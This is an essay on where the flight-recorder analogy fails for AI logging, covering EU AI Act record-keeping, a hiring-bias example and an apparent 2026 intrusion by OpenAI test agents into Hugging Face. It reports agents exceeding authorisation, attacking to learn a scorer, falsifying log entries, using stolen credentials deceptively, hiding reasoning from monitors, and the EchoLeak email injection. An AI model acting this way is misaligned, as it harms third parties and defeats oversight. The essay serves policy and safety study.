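# Where the flight recorder analogy fails for AI logging and traceability

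## What flight recorders do and why people want them for AI

A flight recorder is a crash-protected device that stores data about a flight so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores instrument readings, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound from the flight deck. Since 2017 a number of researchers have argued that robots and other AI systems need an equivalent, and European law will soon require something like it. The equivalent is an AI log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in an AI system, such as its inputs, its outputs, the tools it used and its settings. Its purpose is traceability, which means being able to follow an outcome back through records to the system version, inputs and people that produced it. How useful the comparison is depends largely on why flight recorders work.

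### How a flight recorder works

Sensors and computers throughout the aircraft send readings to the data recorder at fixed intervals. US airline rules specify which readings must be recorded and how often. An airliner built after August 2002 must record at least 88, including altitude once a second, vertical acceleration eight times a second, the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) puts the number on modern aircraft at more than 1,000 and dates the first recorders to 1958.

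Once a flight data recorder's memory is full, each new reading overwrites the oldest. US rules require it to keep the last 25 hours of operation. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives 17 to 25 hours as typical, compared with as little as 30 seconds for the event recorder in a car. A short memory is enough because a crash stops the recording, which preserves the final hours. The voice recorder is a separate unit that also overwrites its oldest audio. It captures what the instruments miss, such as an alarm or what one pilot said to the other. For many years it held two hours, but Europe and the United States have moved to 25 hours for new large airliners.

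Five conditions make flight recorders useful, and only one of them is a property of the device. An airliner crash is obvious and has a definite time and place, so people start looking for the recorder at once. Engineers know what readings such as altitude and engine temperature mean and what they should have been. Every airliner carries a recorder, so any airliner that crashes has one. Official investigators are entitled to the recording, and aviation law generally keeps their inquiry separate from questions of blame. Finally, the recording survives intact because a rugged casing protects it from impact and fire. A manufacturer could easily copy the casing, but the other four conditions took legislation and decades of aircraft engineering to establish.

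### The case for copying it

The best-known version of the idea comes from Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, running continuously. "Black box" is the popular term for the aircraft device, and "ethical" expresses their view that deploying a social robot without one would be irresponsible. In a later account for bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital change, Jirotka extended the proposal to "some AIs" and said the recorder should store timestamped records of the system's internal state, its key decisions and samples of its inputs.

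Winfield told the *Guardian* that without an internal log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened" after an accident. Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"* repeated the remark. An injured person would then depend on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which may not have the means to find out either. A record would let investigators establish what happened and why, and recommend a change to prevent it from happening again. It would also help to settle who is responsible. Jirotka connects this to trust, arguing that people accept flying despite its disasters partly because investigators make each disaster comprehensible.

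Winfield and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2020 with an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, slips from a chair in her kitchen and lies on the floor until a neighbour finds her. The robot, which should have raised the alarm, is wandering about the flat. Its recorder shows that it had been losing its connection to the home's sensor hub on and off for 24 hours, that its camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The log has no entry for the fall. The investigators learn only from interviews that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to call for help. They recommend a backup mobile connection, and fault alerts that go to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose.

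This fictional example is persuasive as an illustration, but it cannot show whether such recorders prevent accidents. Its plot also meets all five of aviation's conditions: the harm is a visible event in one kitchen, the sensor readings have plain meanings, the robot has a working recorder, the data is intact, and the team can access it.

The 2022 draft standard turned the proposal into a specification. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had by then built and tested model recorders for robots including the e-puck and the MIRO. The draft defines three types of record. The first identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. The second is an index that gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The third holds operating data, with new records overwriting the oldest in a loop, as on an aircraft.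 Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot disturb the robot's behaviour. Each record ends in a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which would catch accidental corruption but offer little protection against deliberate changes.

The draft requires a compliant recorder to store almost nothing about the robot's behaviour. It has fields for motor commands, joint positions, touch sensors, camera frames and sound, and one for the robot's decision and the reason for it, but all of them are optional. In the operating records, the mandatory fields are administrative, such as the robot's clock time and the checksum. This is sensible, since a robot without a camera cannot log camera frames, and Winfield and colleagues published the text as a first draft for comment. Aviation rules, by contrast, centre on a compulsory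 list of readings, which regulators could write because airliners resemble one another far more than robots do.

### From proposal to law

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the nearest legal counterpart to a flight recorder requirement. Its logging duties cover high-risk AI systems, which are those used for listed purposes, such as hiring or credit (Annex III), or in certain regulated products (Annex I). *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and by the deployer, which uses it in its work.

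Article 12 thus defines the log by its purposes. aai-institute's compliance guide *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a system that picks out faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Some company guidance, such as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, wrongly presents that list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

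Articles 19 and 26 set how long companies must keep the logs they control. Article 19, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires providers to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. An EU amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, but did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. Cooley, a law firm, attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance.

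The amendment also affects who will have to log. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For some regulated products, the European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent protection. Article 12 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission is to add matching requirements to the machinery rules. If a care robot that counts as machinery, like the one in Rose's flat, has to have a recorder, the requirement will therefore probably come from machinery law.

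Article 12 does not specify what logs must contain, so much depends on the standards. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as setting out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was then one stage behind, at the point where national bodies comment on a draft. The companion has more legal weight because it will tie the technical work to the Act's articles, and a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, now lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and its European version as still a final draft.

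### Redesign the log, or look elsewhere

Some people who want AI logs want something other than a flight recorder. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) admire aviation's practice of tracing an accident through a chain of causes, but they design their record for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. They sort the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors are choices made in developing the agent: its training data, its training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between the model and its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it. Cognitive errors are visible failures in the agent's performance, and the term doesn't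 imply a humanlike mind. The agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out the action incorrectly.

Each kind of cause needs its own evidence, and Ezell and colleagues match them up roughly as follows.

| Record | What it contains | Causes it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside content, written reasoning, actions, outputs, times | All three kinds, depending on the entry |
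| System documentation and access | Training details, change logs, exact version and settings, access to the model itself | Mainly system factors; the version, settings and access also allow a reconstruction |
| Tool information | Which tools the agent had, what they permitted, their state and errors | Contextual factors |

Only the top row resembles a flight recorder. The other rows are needed too, as one of their examples shows. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause this. A log of any one conversation would have recorded the flattery but not its cause.

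Another example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public advisories describe the attack but leave out the details that would explain why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have treated the attacker's text as the user's request, or it may have identified the text as foreign and followed it anyway. These faults need different fixes. To work out which one occurred, investigators would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text the model produced while working, though that text may not reflect what caused the answer. They would also want the change log for Microsoft's defences, to judge whether the patch addressed the cause.

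Under the proposal, an incident report would give the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and a redacted activity log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and release them to investigators on request. In serious cases, they would also give investigators access to the model to rerun the incident. This demands much more than installing a flight recorder with a loop of memory, and it requires investigators who have the authority to make such requests.

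A third position is that the comparison directs effort to the wrong problem. A flight recorder provides evidence about a failure after it happens, to an institution that can act on it. The first national air accident agency dates from 1915, about four decades before flight data recorders. Aviation safety also depends on certifying aircraft before they carry passengers. On this view, if AI has neither investigators nor certifiers, a logging rule supplies only the cheapest part of the system and lets everybody feel that they have dealt with the rest. The money and political attention would do more good in testing before release, or in creating a body with the power to investigate.

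Jirotka concedes much of this, writing that the recorder becomes a safety mechanism only within a process of investigation. The two positions differ mainly on what to build first. A government can set up an investigating body years after a harm, but nobody can go back and record what the system did.

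## Harm with no crash and no official investigator

A plane crash prompts people to open the flight recorder, and the law entitles investigators to read it. Much of the harm that AI systems do involves no comparable event that would prompt anyone to check the logs, and few public bodies, if any, have the job of finding out why an AI system failed.

### A gap that no single entry shows

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen job applicants, and it selects 30% of one group and 24% of another, although the two groups are equally qualified. This is diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people or so long a time that no single event reveals it. Each entry in the AI log shows an application, a score and a decision, and each looks normal because the system rejects most people in both groups. Nobody will see the disparity until somebody calculates the selection rate for each group.

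The gap isn't trivial. Dividing 24 by 30 gives 0.8, which is exactly the line that US federal guidelines drew in 1978, when they treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. But a gap of six points can also arise by chance, so an analyst needs enough applicants to rule chance out. By convention the analyst accepts a 5% risk of finding a gap that isn't there and asks for an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of finding one that is. Those two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of applicants needed in each group is then:

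n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)²

The first term is 2.80 squared, or 7.84. The second, which measures how much the two selection rates vary by chance, is 0.3924. The last is the gap squared, or 0.0036. The formula gives about 855 applicants per group, or 1,710 in all. By then the system has selected about 51 fewer people from the second group than it would have at the first group's rate, and none of those 51 can tell from a rejection letter that anything went wrong.

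This takes longer when fewer people apply. The last column below gives the chance of detecting the gap from six months of logs, the AI Act's minimum retention period.

| Applicants per group each month | Months to reach 855 per group | Chance of detection from six months of logs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34 | 22% |
| 50 | 17 | 38% |
| 100 | 9 | 65% |
| 150 | 6 | 82% |

An employer with 50 applicants per group each month would therefore need 17 months of data. If it deletes its logs after six months, it never holds more than about a third of what it needs. It could keep a running tally instead, but only if it recorded each applicant's group from the start. EU data protection law restricts the use of some of this information, such as ethnic origin. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that the July amendments to the AI Act now let deployers as well as providers process such data to detect bias,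 under strict conditions.

Complaints can take even longer. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday for discrimination in 2023, alleged that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs since 2017. Workday denied discriminating. Six months of logs would cover only a small part of those six years.

A significant difference in outcomes between two groups of applicants is a reason to start an investigation, but it doesn't show the cause, because real groups differ in experience and in the jobs they apply for. The individual entries become useful only once the investigation starts, when investigators can look for the inputs that separate the two groups.

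### An intrusion that took a week to trace

Dramatic failures can also be hard to notice. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The chronology below comes from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs act in ways OpenAI had not authorised | An internal team notices some of this around 26 May |
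| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff link it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A further alert follows the failure of an internal service | Staff find a serious compromise and take the service offline; testing resumes on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None from OpenAI, which does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
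| 19 July | An alert points to later activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff begin shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | It informs Hugging Face, and tells the public on 21 July |

OpenAI learned what its agents had done a week after they finished, as Forlini (2026) also found in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The alert that led to the discovery concerned something else. OpenAI had records of the intrusion all along, but no event showed its staff that those records described an attack on another company.

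None of these dates clearly corresponds to the crash. The intrusion is the obvious candidate, but the compromise of 5 July was already serious, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". With no impact to stop it, a flight recorder with a 25-hour loop would have overwritten the last of the intrusion by 15 July, five days before OpenAI knew there was anything to look for. The evidence survived because OpenAI kept its transcripts, the full text records of each agent's run, for longer.

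### Aviation's institutions and AI's

Three arrangements turn recordings into safer aircraft. First, the regulator must certify the design of each aircraft type before the type carries passengers. Second, if a fault emerges later, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator of the type to inspect, repair or modify their aircraft. Third, an accident board, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates independently of the regulator. The NTSB can compel evidence but cannot fine anybody or write rules. It determines a probable cause and makes recommendations, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

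Aviation oversight can fail. US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing. When one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, they issued a directive within ten days telling pilots how to respond to the suspected fault. A second crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the total deaths to 346. But accident investigators could examine both crashes without Boeing's permission, and within days of the second, authorities around the world had grounded every 737 MAX. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

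The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion needed an invitation. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three people worked on OpenAI's premises for six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the completeness of the data. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the events of May, the later activity on its own systems, and its handling of the incident. It could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

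Within those limits, the investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR stands by its conclusions and calls the exercise an "excellent precedent". But the investigators knew that an unwelcome report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, a difficulty that no accident board faces, and they write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. The arrangement was also voluntary, so a less cooperative company could have refused it.

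### What the AI Act adds

European law has rough counterparts to aviation's certification and corrective orders. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must assess whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. Providers do this themselves for hiring systems and most other listed uses, so the check is weaker than type certification. The corrective powers are closer to aviation's. Under Article 79, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company must do this for every affected system it has made available in the EU.

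Article 73 covers serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a likely causal link with its system, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach that harms people in several member states at once. The provider itself then investigates the incident. It must cooperate with the authorities and tell them before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

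The hiring example could qualify. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that, under the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is serious and affects many people. One of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A lower selection rate is less blatant than exclusion, but the main obstacle to reporting is that nobody would notice a 30-to-24 gap without calculating it, and the 15 days run only from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

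The Act's rules on post-market monitoring could prompt that calculation. They require providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from the systems in use so that they can correct faults. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. If the template includes selection rates by group, it will do more to reveal diffuse harm than Article 73.

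Article 73 covers few incidents for now. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but hiring systems will not count as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect in December 2027. It probably would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion either, because the Act exempts research and testing on AI systems before they reach the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. It is debatable how far that duty extends, because one of the two models involved in the intrusion was an internal prototype and the other became a public product.

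The July amendments strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A&O Shearman notes that companies under its authority should prepare for on-site inspections and fines. The Office therefore has real power to obtain records. But it investigates whether a company has broken the law, while an accident board investigates why something happened. Companies that may be fined for what they reveal to the Office have a reason to reveal as little as possible.

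### American rules and an industry proposal

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days in most cases and New York allows 72 hours. Both laws address catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, so they don't cover a biased hiring tool.

A proposal for Utah is closer to an accident board. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes the proposal by Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts some companies from regulations while they test products under its supervision. Under her proposal, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate harmful incidents together and look for root causes instead of violations. Participating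 companies would pledge to publish the findings, as the NTSB does. The proposal would cover only companies that had asked the state for an exemption, and Sipics thinks a federal version is "a ways off".

The industry's own proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, invited comments on a draft by contributors from companies including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend remedies. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the reportable events, including an AI system entering another organisation's systems without permission. Members would preserve prompts, agent traces and tool calls, send SAFE a first report within four business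 days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

A duty to report near misses might have mattered in July. OpenAI found the compromise of its internal service on Sunday 5 July. If SAFE had existed and had treated that discovery as a near miss, OpenAI's four business days to report it would have ended on Thursday 9 July, two days before the break-in. A confidential report would have made OpenAI describe the problem to outsiders while the tests were still running, though it would not have stopped the agents. SAFE would not help the rejected job applicants, because its reportable events are security breaches.

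Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and that an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and has access to everything it does, "is the flight recorder". But aviation keeps the two separate. NASA's system collects written accounts from pilots, controllers and others about things that nearly went wrong, and it excludes accidents, the events flight recorders are meant for.

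The difference affects whether people will report. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, recalls straying into restricted airspace after another transmission garbled part of an instruction. Accascina reported the mistake because the report went to NASA, which has no power to punish, and because prompt reporting brought anonymity and limited immunity. SAFE has no such public intermediary. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and members would get no legal protection for what they disclosed. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, commented that lawmakers were unlikely to grant AI companies immunity after a summer of security failures. Flores added that radar shows controllers where an aircraft is even if the pilot doesn't report it, while an AI oversight body would depend on what companies chose to disclose. In September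 the alliance behind SAFE still listed the draft as a request for comments.

### What aviation does between crashes

Defenders of the comparison can reply that aviation also learns from flights that end safely. Airlines download data from routine flights and use software to find events such as hard landings or approaches that were too fast. Analysts then look for patterns, such as a runway where many crews descend too steeply. International standards require such a programme for airlines' larger aircraft, and near-miss reports add people's accounts of the same events.

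This is a much better model for diffuse harm than the crash recorder. In hiring, it would mean calculating selection rates every month without waiting for a complaint. It would also shorten the delay, because a provider can pool data from many customers. If 40 employers each had 25 applicants per group a month, the provider would have data on 1,000 per group in the first month, while one employer would need 34 months to reach 855. The analyst would have to compare the groups within each employer before combining the results, because one group may apply more often to employers that reject nearly everyone.

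The parallel is still incomplete. Engineers agreed long ago on what counts as a hard landing, and they can see one in the data from a single flight, whereas a selection gap appears only in aggregate data. People have to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference matters, so routine analysis misses gaps that nobody thought to measure.

Another reply is that AI systems resemble a fleet. Every copy of a model has the same trained parameters, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and what a provider learns from one customer's case can help it protect the rest. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for everyone in a day, whereas an airline has to take each aircraft out of service. Shared flaws also make the harm worse until they are fixed, because an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's system may face the same system at the next employer.

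At present, lessons about AI flaws are poorly shared. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) observes that researchers who find a flaw often tell nobody, or tell one developer when several have the same problem. It proposes a coordination centre to pass reports on. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a system designed to send a single report to everyone it concerns (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when it launched. Even if the system worked perfectly, it could only advise recipients, and could not compel them to act as an airworthiness directive does.

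Governments can create the missing authority, as they did for aviation, but the American history shows that this can take decades. Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate air accidents in 1926. The department also ran the navigation aids, and after a crash killed a senator in 1935, a Senate committee blamed those aids while the department blamed the airline. Congress set up a separate safety board in 1938, but it lasted only two years. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975. The AI Act already instructs the Commission to consider, when it reviews enforcement, whether the EU needs a dedicated agency. That agency would enforce the Act, so creating an independent investigator would require a further decision.

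## Whether anyone can read the logs and find the cause

Even if an investigator has the power to demand an AI system's log and the log is complete, someone still has to store it, read it and work out from it why the system failed. Explaining the failure is by far the hardest of these jobs, and storing the log is the easiest.

### Storing text and storing internal states

A modern flight data recorder may take in 1,024 words of data a second, each 12 bits long. That is 1,536 bytes a second, or about 138 megabytes (MB) over 25 hours.

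Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about four characters in English. The text of an AI agent's million-token run therefore takes up about 4 MB, and the flight recorder's memory could hold 34 such runs.

The computation behind the text is far bulkier. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 126 layers that each produce 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, the layer outputs for one token come to:

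126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes, or about 4.1 MB

Thirty-four tokens, a sentence or two, would overfill the flight recorder. Kimi K2, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is narrower, with 61 layers of 7,168 numbers each, so it would take 159 tokens to overfill the recorder.

| Record | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| 25 hours of flight data | 138 MB |
| Text of a million-token run | 4 MB |
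| Layer outputs for that run, Kimi K2 | 870,000 MB |
| Layer outputs for that run, Llama 3.1 405B | 4,100,000 MB |

Companies don't need to store the layer outputs if they keep the model. The outputs depend only on the model's parameters and the text, so an investigator who has both can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. The only random step is the choice of each next token, and the transcript shows which token the system chose. For this to work, the company must keep, along with the log, the exact version of the model and every token the model received, including standing instructions that users never see.

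### Thirty-two years of reading

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much text a serious incident can generate. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They also had 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used to communicate. Most of the entries were fragments of files. When reassembled, the entries made up about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

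If each transcript were only a million tokens long, the set would contain 1.3 billion tokens, or about 975 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, which is about 32 working years of 2,000 hours each. The three investigators, reading eight hours a day for their six days on site, could not have finished three transcripts of that length between them.

They had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which accounts for the roughly $400,000 of free model use. By their last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read 1.3 billion tokens once in just over three minutes. METR says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without this help.

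The AI readers made mistakes, though. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Less obviously, the readers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI reader's account did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the episode, it suggested that the first may have overstated how worrying the behaviour was.

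The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so checking their work also required a lot of reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice of reader because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. The investigators saw no specific sign that it had lied, but they could not rule it out. METR believes that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. AI readers are therefore useful for finding the passages that matter, but their interpretations of those passages are unreliable. Using another developer's model as a second reader would remove one obvious conflict of interest, but people would still need to check the analysis.

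The records were also incomplete. Each transcript gave approximate times for the run's start and end but none for individual actions, which even the simplest flight recorder would supply. The investigators had to estimate those times, and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. To measure how much was missing, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, often because a reset of the agent's software environment had erased recent history. Over 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was small and obvious.

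The choice of which transcripts to read also affected the inquiry. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for agents that had used the message board. With this material, the investigators could date the main events to within hours, but they still don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

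### Written reasoning as evidence

Many of the most useful passages in the transcripts were the agents' written reasoning. METR concluded from these passages and the messages that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, and less to steal the answers. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway. An aircraft's instruments provide nothing comparable, so an AI log can offer more than a flight recorder in this respect.

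How far investigators can trust a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT), depends on what they want to learn from it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process, such as which steps a model took, from questions about influence, meaning why it gave the answer it did. If a hiring system's reasoning compares an applicant's experience with the job's requirements, that is evidence about process. But if the applicant's name tipped the decision, the text may not show it, and a discrimination inquiry most needs to establish that kind of influence.

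Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release for properties that make oversight possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A log of such a task could contain the question and the right answer but nothing about how the model reached it.

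This seems to be a by-product of general progress. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that are better at predicting text can also do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can increase the model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for how well overseers can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

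AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching. An altimeter gives the same reading whether or not the aircraft carries a recorder, but a recording requirement could reduce the useful evidence from AI agents if they know about it.

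Even if the model writes out its full reasoning, the deployer may not receive it. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI returns only summaries to its customers and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default.

### Looking inside the model

If the text is incomplete, investigators can examine the model's internals, which they can recompute as described above. One tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect a particular concept in the layer outputs. Another is training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples contributed most to a behaviour. Investigators can also compare the model's parameters with those of an earlier version that behaved well.

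Demand for such work is growing. Anthropic's interpretability team studies how models work internally. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has moved towards safety work that could be useful soon, partly because it worries that models' written reasoning will reveal less.

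The techniques cannot yet settle a dispute about causes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to treat the results as indicators, not automatic proof. In large models the methods are often approximate, depend on assumptions, and are hard for others to reproduce. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly cautions that many monitoring methods are new and have poorly understood limits. An engineer can check a suspect temperature sensor against a known temperature, but nobody has an equally simple check for a tool meant to detect what a model was "thinking".

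### Running the model again

Replay means running the same model again on the recorded inputs to see whether the behaviour recurs. It can fail for several reasons, and the simplest is chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the system usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a few reruns will probably miss it. An investigator would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 reruns, and would need 299 reruns for a 95% chance.

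The information a system used may also have changed since the incident. Many systems search a store of documents before they answer, and somebody may have edited those documents. A website that an agent used may be different a month later. In the Hugging Face case, each agent was also reacting to messages from hundreds of others, so rerunning one properly would require everything it had read on the board, in the same order.

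The original model may no longer be available, because a provider can retire it or update it without telling customers. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the incident, so the outside investigators could not query it. A replay may still be possible one day, but only if OpenAI agrees to decrypt the model.

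A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, a problem with no equivalent in mechanical testing. In one of the pre-release tests that 凤凰网 describes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. That doesn't show that the suspicion changed its behaviour each time, but an investigator who fails to reproduce an incident will have to consider whether the model behaved differently because it suspected a test.

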